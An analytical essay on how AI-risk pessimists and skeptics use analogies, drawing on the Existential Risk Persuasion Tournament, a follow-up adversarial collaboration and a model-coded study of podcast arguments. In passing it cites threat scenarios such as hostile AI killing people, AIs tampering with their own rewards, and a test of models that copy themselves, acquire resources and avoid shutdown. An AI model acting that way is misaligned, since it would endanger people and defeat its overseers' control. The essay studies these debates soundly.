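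Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to pay people for accuracy, so for questions beyond 2030 the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good rationales. These payments gave participants a reason to understand and persuade their opponents, but little reason to attack weak analogies on their own side. The scrutiny gap depends on how often people do that.

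Hadshar reports median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
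| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts and superforecasters correspond only roughly to pessimists and skeptics. One superforecaster initially put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at 21.9%, while the median expert put it at 3% by 2100, a middle position that a study of double standards might leave out. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts had probably heard the pessimists' usual analogies before.

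Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the difference. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. They defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

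### How little the groups moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, however, reports some movement within the groups. The spread of superforecasters' estimates for the arrival of advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two people could have produced that increase.

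*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people, particularly the strongest believers in AI risk, were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. These believers made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where being wrong could soon embarrass them. They also overestimated how much long-run AI risk other people would predict.

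This is the closest the tournament comes to a finding about one camp, but it is based on forecasts, not on how anyone treated an argument. Someone who thinks only far more capable AI is dangerous would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and high ones for 2100. And people can overestimate how many others share their worries just because they spend a lot of time with people who do.

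Similarly, the reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' forecasts, don't show that skeptics judge arguments more fairly. Hadshar found that the people with the best scores tended to see less risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts with each other.

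Participants also attributed the lack of movement to poor discussion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in a reader's comment on Hadshar's post on AI risk, thought that the organizers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions, and that discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Another participant recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion at all. If that was typical, some analogies may have gone unchallenged because few people read them.

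### The record of past AI forecasts

The reference class both sides argued over most was the record of earlier predictions about AI. Several teams cited this record as a reason for lower forecasts. Team 336 mentioned bold claims by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that had not come true, and team 340 wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had erred toward extreme optimism.

Other forecasters used more recent predictions to argue the opposite. Team 343 noted that machine learning had lately been reaching milestones sooner than expected. Team 344 cited a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, where people had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the one related to safety. Team 341 thought the main difference was between "projecting from very recent trends" and taking the long view of AI, an idea that has been around for about 75 years.

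The two sides were therefore using the same kind of evidence from different periods. A double standard would require one person to accept whichever period suited the conclusion, but the summaries come from different teams, each with members who disagreed. For example, team 336 cited Kurzweil for his failed predictions, while team 341 listed him among the people whose long study of the subject might deserve some deference.

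McCluskey gives the clearest account of someone challenging this reference class. He wrote that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the same sort of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. He granted that their inference was natural, because an industry rarely switches quickly from decades of overstating its progress to understating it, but he thought this had happened. His complaint about unequal attention may be fair, but it is one side's account, and he doesn't report how closely the same superforecasters examined comparisons they liked.

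### Raccoons, supply chains and nanobots

Skeptical forecasters often said that killing nearly everyone would be very hard. Team 343 argued that a hostile AI would have no more reason to hunt down people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons, because neither would threaten it. Team 344 added that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes survive without the rest of civilization.

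The natural objection to the raccoon comparison is that an AI could kill remote people without hunting them. Team 338 imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Team 343's own summary includes an AI that cools the planet to suit its computers, which would harm most wildlife. Neither team presented its scenario as an answer to the raccoon comparison, so a researcher would have to decide whether to count either one as a challenge to it.

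Team 337's summary includes an argument for lower risk that compares people to ants. The writer allowed that AIs might see humans as ants, a nuisance that is easy to deal with, but argued that AIs would more likely control people than destroy them, because people could be useful. Anyone sorting analogies by source case alone would wrongly count this one as pessimistic.

On the pessimists' side, team 337 argued that an AI could do great harm by taking control of supply chains, and cited the disruptions during COVID as evidence. Hadshar quotes nobody making the obvious objection that those disruptions came nowhere near killing a tenth of humanity. Perhaps the team didn't question the analogy because it supported their view, or perhaps somebody objected and Hadshar left it out of the summary.

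The rationales contain many other comparisons. Some of those below come from Hadshar's post on AI spending and efficiency. Both matter to the dispute because they affect how soon powerful AI could arrive.

| Comparison | Conclusion it supported | Objection in the quoted rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, where the last tenth of the problem takes most of the work (team 343) | Slower AI progress | None |
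| Earlier machine learning methods, which made big gains and then ran into limits (team 343) | Slower AI progress | None |
| The Manhattan Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the fusion project ITER (team 337) | Much higher spending on AI | None specific to it; team 338 reported that lower forecasts started from current project costs |
| A 44-fold gain in the efficiency of training image classifiers (teams 336 and 340) | Faster AI progress | Such rates usually fall back toward the average, though the technology is young (team 337) |
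| Eric Drexler's "grey goo" of self-replicating nanobots (team 341) | Higher risk | Drexler later retreated from the idea (team 341); nobody has shown how an AI would make and spread such things at scale (team 343) |
| A successor to the Stuxnet computer worm that starts a nuclear war (team 341) | Higher risk | None specific to it; others doubted that people would let AI control nuclear weapons |
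| Thermobaric bombs, which can already do what swarms of killer drones might do (team 342) | Lower risk | None |

The objections mostly concern mechanisms and quantities, such as who would build the nanobots or how long a growth rate can last. Team 337 goes further in its remark about training efficiency, objecting to a trend and then offering a reason why this case might be an exception. AgentMa would recognize this move, but the team's reason, that the technology is young, can be checked and would apply equally to other young technologies.

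The skeptical essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past cases can't give a reliable estimate of the risk of AI extinction because no suitable reference class exists. Anyone who accepts this should also reject the argument, which team 341 recorded, that a disaster on this scale is very unlikely given the base rate. It would be a double standard to use the essay's argument against the experts' 3% while relying on a base rate to defend 0.38%.

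### What the team summaries hide

Hadshar identifies most quotations only by question and team number. Since the teams were mixed, a reader usually can't tell whether a superforecaster or an expert made a comparison, or what that person thought about AI risk. A few passages are more specific. Team 341 attributes an argument about AIs tampering with their own rewards to "the team's AI expert". Team 342 names Chris Fong and SnapDragon as wanting to give Eliezer Yudkowsky's views less weight because of his past predictions. Neither passage shows how these people judged a comparison that helped the other side.

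Objections are hard to attribute too. Team 343 lists ways that an AI might kill people and follows some of them with doubts in parentheses. A pessimist may have written both the list and the doubts, scrutinizing an argument for their own view, or a skeptic may have added the doubts as ordinary criticism of an opponent.

Hadshar notes three passages that teams labelled as arguments for lower forecasts although they supported higher ones, including the scenario about cooling the planet. Williams warns that the wikis are neither a complete review of forecasters' opinions nor a consensus. The Institute has released the forecasts as data, but readers can't tell from a probability which arguments the forecaster rejected.

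### Who turned out to be right

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarized the findings in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The percentages below are the probabilities the groups gave to what happened.

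| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

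The experts were more accurate on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may have done better on AI simply because they expected faster technological change in general, which would also explain their larger error on hydrogen.

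The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%, though only five experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn from the 2030 results whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risk.

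These results don't show who applies double standards. A forecaster who expects every heavily promoted technology to arrive late would have been wrong about the Olympiad and right about hydrogen, while using one standard. Another might assume that AI trends will continue but not believe in cheap green hydrogen until somebody produces it. That forecaster would have been right both times while using two standards, which may or may not be justified. The Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't favor either camp's view of extinction.

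The tournament results make a new test for double standards possible. In 2022, skeptics could cite a history of overoptimistic AI forecasts as a reference class, but the more recent history of forecasts that underestimated progress is less favorable to their view. Skeptics who relied on the older record and now call the newer one unrepresentative should be able to explain why the older one was representative. Pessimists who dismissed the older record and now cite the newer one should also be able to justify treating them differently. When the Institute called back a few of its forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most of them kept their forecasts. That alone is not evidence of a double standard, because faster progress need not mean much more risk. Judging whether they applied one would require knowing their reasons.

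The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts repeatedly, could be a better source of such reasons if it releases each person's rationales under the same ID in every survey. Researchers could then classify how one person treated different comparisons over time. Selected quotations without IDs would have the same problem as the team wikis. Even complete rationales would mostly contain comparisons the panelists chose themselves, so researchers would still need to ask them about analogies from the other side.

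## What the adversarial collaboration recorded

The tournament's team summaries seldom show who made a comparison or who rejected it. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up, an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran it, gave the skeptics aliases beginning with A to K and the concerned participants aliases beginning with P to Z, and reprinted several of their arguments at length. Readers can therefore follow individuals. A skeptic called Blake, for example, attacks one comparison and relies on another.

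### Eight weeks of argument

The adversarial collaboration asked its participants for "cruxes", questions whose answers would most change people's beliefs about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of the questions had an answer due by 2030. Such projects usually test the two sides' competing predictions instead, as Isch, Tetlock and Clark explain in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025).

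The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had written good rationales. The organizers expected the eleven concerned experts to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Each participant also had a call with someone from the other group every two weeks, and each was supposed to summarize the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls. The organizers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour.

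The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organizers also gave the skeptics a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing for taking AI very seriously, and held three question sessions for them with experts on AI risk. The skeptics therefore encountered more arguments against their view and had more time to object to them. Counting each group's objections would make the skeptics look more critical even if both groups applied the same standards.

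Few participants changed their minds much. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public starting to attend to AI risk. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error.

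### What each side could repeat back

At the end, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants attributed to the skeptics the arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for risk is mostly theoretical, which matched what the skeptics had written. The skeptics correctly listed fast progress, the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend), and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless. They also credited the concerned side with an argument it seldom made, that people should be cautious about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones.

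Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they never asked participants directly whether the other group understood them, and some volunteered that it didn't. Three concerned participants and one skeptic said they were dissatisfied with the other side.

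Being able to state an argument also doesn't show that someone judged it fairly. Blake, who put the risk at about 0.2%, wrote on the concerned side's behalf that skeptics were "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates". A person can state that objection accurately and still be less critical of base rates that support their own view.

### The fourth hypothesis

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement between pessimists and skeptics. The fourth was that the two groups differ about more than AI, including what counts as good evidence. The researchers call their discussion of this explanation a set of observations and leave a detailed analysis to others.

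The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. They pointed out that new technology takes a long time to develop and spread, that people respond to danger, and that events rarely follow anyone's theory. Gus, a skeptic, believed that thought experiments about why an AI would seek power deserved "a high degree of skepticism". The concerned group thought AI would change the world so much that base rates (how often something has happened in the past) would be a poor guide, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. They also started from a different piece of history, in which the arrival of humans often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents.

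Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely beside something much smarter.

A concerned participant called Teshi described a similar split in how people calculated. Skeptics list the events that extinction would require, multiply their probabilities and get a small number. Teshi's own side does the same for survival and also gets a small number. Teshi called the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure". Both groups accept that a long series of specific events is improbable, but they disagree about what happens if one of those events doesn't happen. Skeptics who count only the steps to extinction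 are applying that rule to just one side, as are pessimists who count only the steps to safety.

### Extinct mammals and living cockroaches

The concerned group's use of mammal extinctions as an analogy looks inconsistent with its distrust of base rates, since the effect of humans on other species is itself a record of past cases. Wesley, a concerned participant, told Blake that reference classes are less useful than usual in forecasts about AI. But in a forum thread with two skeptics, Eve and Dean, Wesley cited what happened to other human species when *Homo sapiens* appeared.

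Wesley had a possible defense, based on a comment in the final survey that different reference classes suggest different starting points, and that this should at least cast doubt on extremely confident ones. Someone can consistently use the extinct species to argue against a forecast of 0.1% without using them to calculate a forecast of 25%. But Rosenberg and colleagues describe the group as holding a stronger view, that humanity's prospects are grim as soon as AI is much more capable than people. To support that view, the comparison has to show what is likely, so the differences between the extinct species' case and AI matter a great deal.

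Blake named one such difference, writing that competition for limited resources has driven extinctions in the past, but a very smart AI could presumably use the kinds of energy that are abundant in the universe and leave ours alone. It would also have no genes to pass on, and so less reason to multiply. This objection is fair because it concerns the mechanism that is supposed to carry over from past extinctions to AI.

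One concerned participant did treat the comparison as data and looked again at how often other species had died out after humans arose. This person found the record "substantially less bleak" than expected and lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the evidence once as the extinction rate of non-human species and once as the fate of other species of the genus *Homo*. In either case, the participant scrutinized an analogy that supported their own view, which is the reverse of a double standard, though only one of the eleven reported doing so.

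Blake's best-known attack was on a comparison between an AI wiping out people and people wiping out cockroaches. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the attack but not the comment that provoked it. Blake asked what evidence there was that any society had ever tried, or would ever try, to make cockroaches extinct. People kill the ones in their homes, but most kinds live nowhere near people. Blake thought it took "a leap of (misanthropic) faith" to believe that humanity would hunt down every one.

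The objection is a good one. Cockroaches are still here, so they can illustrate survival as easily as extermination, much like the raccoons in the tournament. But Blake was also asking for a historical record, which Blake's own comparisons don't always include.

### How Blake treated welcome comparisons

Blake's longest reprinted exchange is with a moderator who was arguing the concerned side's case. On April 18 Blake wrote that nobody should presume to know what a sentient AI would think, any more than they could know the mind of another godlike entity. On April 24 Blake argued that an AI obsessed with acquiring resources would not fit the traits Blake associated with the most intelligent beings on Earth, "whether human or animal". This argument supports the skeptics with an analogy from people and clever animals to AI that has no record behind it. The concerned group's comparison also draws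 on humans, as the intelligent beings that wiped out the mammoths.

This is probably the clearest candidate for a double standard in the reprinted exchanges. Blake did hedge it by giving the dangerous kind of AI a nonzero chance and including it in the forecast.

The next day Blake was more even-handed. When the moderator suggested that an AI might kill everyone by accident, for example by cooling the planet to suit its data centers, Blake replied that training might equally give an AI a "dog-like need to please people" and lead to a heaven on Earth. Blake said the question for both stories was whether they were likely. Blake used the dog to show that a pleasant story is as easy to invent as an unpleasant one, not to claim that AI would be like a dog.

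In the same message Blake listed earlier fears that had come to little: the population bomb, the panic over Halley's Comet, the Y2K computer bug and nuclear war, though Blake admitted that the outcome of the last is still undecided. The list, like Yann LeCun's, could be criticized for survivorship bias. Y2K is also a doubtful example, because programmers spent years fixing old code beforehand. The moderator raised neither point, thanked Blake and went back to asking about resources. Lists of attacks on analogies leave out cases like this one, where an opponent let an analogy pass.

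### Other people's comparisons

Several other participants tested comparisons that suited them, or accepted part of one that didn't.

Claire, a skeptic, compared AI's relationship to people with people's relationship to ants, and observed that people mostly let ants be. Pascal, from the concerned group, had asked whether it would matter if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Claire conceded that if people could kill all ants with that small a share of their resources, "maybe we do take them out". Flint, another skeptic, agreed that extermination requiring so few resources would sway them.

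Ike, also a skeptic, used humans' treatment of other species to argue both for and against AI risk. Ike accepted that an AI might kill people without meaning to, as humans have killed off many species, but argued that humans had never set out to eliminate a species as a threat, so a far more powerful AI would have little reason to do that to us. These are different conclusions, so Ike was not being inconsistent.

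On a call with Blake, Wesley compared the situation with AI to a driver who is still steering but whose accelerator is stuck, so the car keeps going faster. Wesley immediately volunteered a flaw in the comparison, which is that an onlooker who says the driver has been fine so far and will stay fine seems stupid, while people who reason this way about AI do not. Blake called the comparison "valid to a point" but added that forecasting extinction by 2100 is like predicting a crash between mile marker 1 and mile marker 1.1.

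The exchange between Kim and Xander is a plainer case of someone rejecting an unwelcome comparison. Kim, a skeptic, doubted that AI research would speed itself up explosively, because many technologies have helped to produce more of themselves without explosive growth. Books spread the knowledge needed to print books, and trucks carry truck parts. Xander, from the concerned group, answered that these cases were "disanalogous". Xander argued that the number of people inventing things has long limited economic growth, and that AI, unlike books and trucks, could add inventors far faster than a human population grows. Xander then relied on economic models of digital minds, which nobody had been able to test, and Dean objected that data centers take years to build and that there were not enough chips. Xander's reason for rejecting Kim's comparison was relevant, but the exchange doesn't show whether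 Xander held welcome comparisons to the same test.

### One preference or two standards

These results may mean that each group lowers its standards for comparisons it likes, with skeptics trusting only their own speculation and the concerned trusting history only when it is about extinction. They may instead mean that each group has one consistent preference, skeptics for track records and demonstrations and the concerned for reasoning about mechanisms, and that the two kinds of evidence happen to support different conclusions. Rosenberg and colleagues lean toward differences in worldview as the explanation, but they mention motivated thinking as a possibility and say they don't know why the groups prefer different kinds of reasoning.

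The readings make different predictions about how people treat a kind of evidence they distrust when it supports a conclusion they welcome. A skeptic who really distrusts theory should distrust it even when it is reassuring. One of the project's questions comes close to testing this. Participants had to suppose that by 2030 there is a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who have thought about it carefully expect to work. The median concerned participant's forecast would then fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.10%.

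These answers fit the idea of consistent preferences. The concerned would accept reassuring theory as readily as alarming theory, and the skeptics would ignore theory even when it supports them. But some skeptics may have kept their forecasts unchanged because a forecast of 0.10% has little room to fall. The question also let the concerned team choose the experts who would decide whether the solution counted, and the skeptics may have distrusted those experts more than the theory.

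Skeptics also said what would change their minds. The median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concluded by 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. One skeptic, James, said such a finding might not mean much, because the models might only just pass or might have these abilities without any way to harm people. He gave these reasons before seeing any result, so he is less open to the pessimists' complaint that skeptics ask for demonstrations and then explain them away.

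The most direct test would be to see how strictly skeptics judge their own untested comparisons, and the project produced many. Ash argued that violence has downsides for the attacker, which is one reason animal predators are careful about when they attack. James compared humanity to an immune system that will react when an AI does something bad. An unnamed skeptic expected AIs to "grow up" with human values because each would descend from earlier AIs trained on human data. Nobody had observed a powerful AI behaving in any of these ways. Someone who demands real-world evidence that AIs will seek power should demand it for these claims too. Rosenberg and colleagues quote these remarks without any replies, so readers can't tell whether other skeptics objected.

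On the call, Wesley tried another kind of test, asking Blake to imagine the arrival of aliens who are far more intelligent than us, want completely different things and find oxygen poisonous. If Blake still expected humanity to survive because it always has, the two disagreed about how to use history. If Blake would be terrified, the two agreed about that and disagreed about whether AI would be like the aliens. The question resembles Steven Byrnes's fleet of alien spaceships, except that Wesley could put it to an actual skeptic. Blake agreed that this was the right way to divide the problem but never said how frightening the aliens would be. When Wesley asked whether Blake expected powerful AI to be harmless or just to arrive late, Blake didn't rule out either.

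A test on other subjects would also help. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute says it would like to know whether skeptics also distrust long theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether trust in such arguments is correlated with forecasting accuracy. If skeptics are just as wary of theory on a subject where they have no stake, their wariness about AI is probably sincere, although people can also choose a rule because it gives the answer they want and then follow it faithfully.

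### Whose change of mind would count

The project also measured how much each group would learn if experts changed their minds. One question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030, up from about 0.4%. Another was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say their estimate of existential risk had halved.

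The organizers scored each question by how much a person expected its answer to change their forecast. They compared this with the most that anyone could learn, which is what they would get from knowing for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe. In symbols,

$$\text{share of maximum} = \frac{P(C)\,D(p_{\text{yes}}, p) + P(\text{not } C)\,D(p_{\text{no}}, p)}{H(p)}.$$

Here $C$ is the event in the question, $p$ is the person's present forecast of the catastrophe, and $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the forecasts they would make if $C$ did or did not happen. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new forecast is from the old one, and $H(p)$, the entropy, is the average gain from knowing the truth. For example, someone might put the catastrophe at 20% and the event at 35%, and change the first forecast to 28% if the event happened or 15.7% if it didn't. The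 question would then be worth about 2% of the maximum, which was high by the project's standards.

| Event by 2030 | Median share of maximum, skeptics | Median share of maximum, concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become much more worried | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers become much less worried | 0% | 2.43% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among its own kind of expert. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecast at all if those researchers changed their minds. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they couldn't convince Gus now, a change in their opinion wouldn't necessarily do so either. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people took a change of mind as a sign that something important had happened by 2030, but only when they trusted the reasoning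 of whoever had changed their mind.

The two questions are not equivalent, so the 0% does not by itself show closed-mindedness, even though the concerned would learn at least something from superforecasters. In each case, a group is asked how it would react if its own experts moved toward its opponents, or if its opponents' experts moved toward it. People will often learn less when opponents adopt their view than when allies abandon it.

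The scoring also makes reassuring news look nearly worthless to a skeptic. For example, a skeptic might forecast a 0.1% risk, give the alignment researchers' change of mind a 3% chance (the skeptics' median), and say they would halve their forecast if it happened. Halving a forecast is quite a strong reaction, but the formula gives it only about 0.06% of the maximum score. A fairer test of trust would keep the direction of the news the same and vary only its source, for instance by asking skeptics how they would react if superforecasters, or alignment researchers, became more worried.

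Trusting some experts more than others is also different from judging analogies by unequal standards. Someone could ignore everything alignment researchers believe and still judge their analogies fairly.

### How far the record can be trusted

Nobody counted analogies in this project. The organizers were looking for questions that would change forecasts, and the analogies came up along the way. They reprinted a few exchanges to show what the discussion was like, so the cases of Blake, Claire and Xander can't show how often either camp applied double standards. Blake appears often here because Blake appears often in the samples, perhaps only because Blake wrote a lot.

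The participants were also unusual for their camps. The organizers picked people who could explain their views and work with opponents, and moderators stepped in when a discussion turned combative. The participants therefore probably applied fewer double standards than people who argue about AI on social media. In a group of eleven, one or two people can also change the median.

Members of the same group sometimes disagreed. The organizers asked whether a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely. Five of the concerned participants thought it would, and six thought it would make one less likely. Vincent took such growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, while Stella took it as a sign that people had learned to control it. A comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution could therefore suit one pessimist's view but not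 another's.

The focus on extinction adds to this problem. A reader who commented on the Institute's summary gave probabilities similar to the concerned group's, except that they put extinction at perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. They thought the emphasis on extinction was possibly misleading. For someone with that view, the survival of cockroaches matters much less, because people could leave every cockroach alive and still decide what happens to the places where cockroaches live.

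People's answers about what they would do in hypothetical cases were not very reliable. One question supposed that by 2030 AIs had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe, given those events, was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the version that took about an hour. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular government policies would hardly change their forecasts, but several then lowered their forecasts because governments had begun to pay attention. The figures for experts changing their minds also came from ten-minute answers, and the organizers dropped four people's answers to the superforecaster question because the probabilities were inconsistent or implausible.

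A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The journal page, as copied by the reference site Longterm Wiki, lists it at 17 pages, while the original report has 150. An article that short has little room for the reprinted arguments, so the original remains the better source on how participants handled analogies. Peer review also doesn't change the fact that the groups were small and that nobody counted how often participants applied double standards.

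The Forecasting Research Institute has published anonymized data and the code for its calculations, so others can check the forecasts and the information scores. Measuring a scrutiny gap would require the full conversations. The organizers' recordings of the calls between opponents would be a good place to start.

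## Studies that code the arguments of many speakers

A study by Koçak and colleagues, revised in September 2026, covers far more people than the 22 whom the adversarial collaboration followed closely. It analyzes the guests who discussed AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast in episodes 1 to 493, except for two that were unavailable. The researchers found 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk, with 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The guests used many analogies, but the researchers had no category for them and did not count them, so readers have to look for them in the appendix.

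### How the models took the interviews apart

Language models first summarized what each guest said about AI risk, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately extracted each conclusion from the summary, along with the premises supporting it. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced the final one. It sorted the premises into five types:

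- factual (something is or was the case)
- forecast (something will happen)
- causal (one thing leads to another)
- definitional (what counts as what)
- evaluative (something is good or bad)

The models also added premises that a guest seemed to assume but didn't state. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one of these unstated premises.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. In an earlier round, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109. The students worked from the summaries, so they would not have noticed if the models had left out an analogy when summarizing an interview.

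### What the two sides' arguments are made of

Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones (5.85 versus 5.47). Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt they had to argue at greater length. We can infer little about the quality of the arguments from this difference, because several premises can be steps in one argument or separate arguments for the same conclusion. Yann LeCun's 15 premises, for example, form three separate arguments for his optimistic conclusion.

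Within a topic, the two sides used a similar mix of premise types. This is a little surprising, because in the adversarial collaboration the skeptics preferred track records and the concerned group preferred reasoning about mechanisms. If the podcast guests had differed in the same way, the optimists might have used more factual premises and the pessimists more causal ones. But the factual type is broad enough to include both the history of turbojets and LeCun's remark that doomers imagine superintelligence arriving in a single event, so it could easily obscure a preference for track records.

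The models compared the optimistic conclusions on existential risk with the pessimistic ones to find root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the same two speakers. Causal claims made up 40% of the roots and forecasts 26%. Factual claims made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots.

Disputes over analogies would fit this pattern. Hardly anyone denies that turbojets became reliable, but people disagree about whether AI will become reliable in the same way, which is a causal claim or a forecast. However, the percentages don't show how many of the root disagreements involved an analogy.

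### Whether past technology is a guide to jobs

The clearest dispute about a comparison is in the 120 conclusions on employment. Eight optimistic speakers argued that earlier technologies destroyed some jobs and created others, and that AI will do the same. Two pessimistic speakers gave the kind of reply AgentMa complained about, saying in effect that AI is different because it affects everything more fundamentally, so it will destroy more jobs than it creates.

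Pessimists about jobs also relied on history. One argued that new technology had made truck drivers' skills less valuable and pushed down their pay. Another noted that the rise of cars had quickly devalued skills such as saddle making, and concluded that nobody can reliably predict what AI will do to jobs. As a group, pessimists about jobs both rejected and used historical comparisons, but the catalogue of arguments doesn't name the speakers, so readers can't tell whether any one person did both.

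Forecasts made up almost half of the root disagreements about jobs. In the abstract of an earlier version, Koçak and colleagues instead attributed this dispute to causal premises about whether past theories apply to AI. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the claim that AI will follow the old pattern is a forecast based on a causal belief. Premise types are therefore a poor substitute for a category that records analogies directly.

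The debate over jobs also divides people differently from the debate over extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, for example, argued that talk about aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job displacement. Someone like that could worry about jobs because AI is unlike past technologies, but dismiss extinction because past alarms proved false. A researcher who tracked the same speaker across both topics could ask what justified relying on the past in one case and not the other.

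### Turbojets and perpetual motion

Koçak and colleagues use LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy as their main example of a disagreement about existential risk. Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, according to Field. LeCun concluded that the risks are overstated and that people can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures, while Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both men made comparisons, which the models sorted into three types.

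| Speaker | Comparison or contrast | Type assigned |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Engineers made turbojets safe by refining them for decades | Factual |
| LeCun | Technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures | Factual |
| LeCun | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative AIs like a spam filter | Causal |
| LeCun | Social species have a drive to dominate, but people have little reason to give AI one | Factual |
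| Yampolskiy | Controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine | Definitional |
| Yampolskiy | It is like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century | Causal |
| Yampolskiy | People can recover from cybersecurity failures, but not from an existential catastrophe | Factual |

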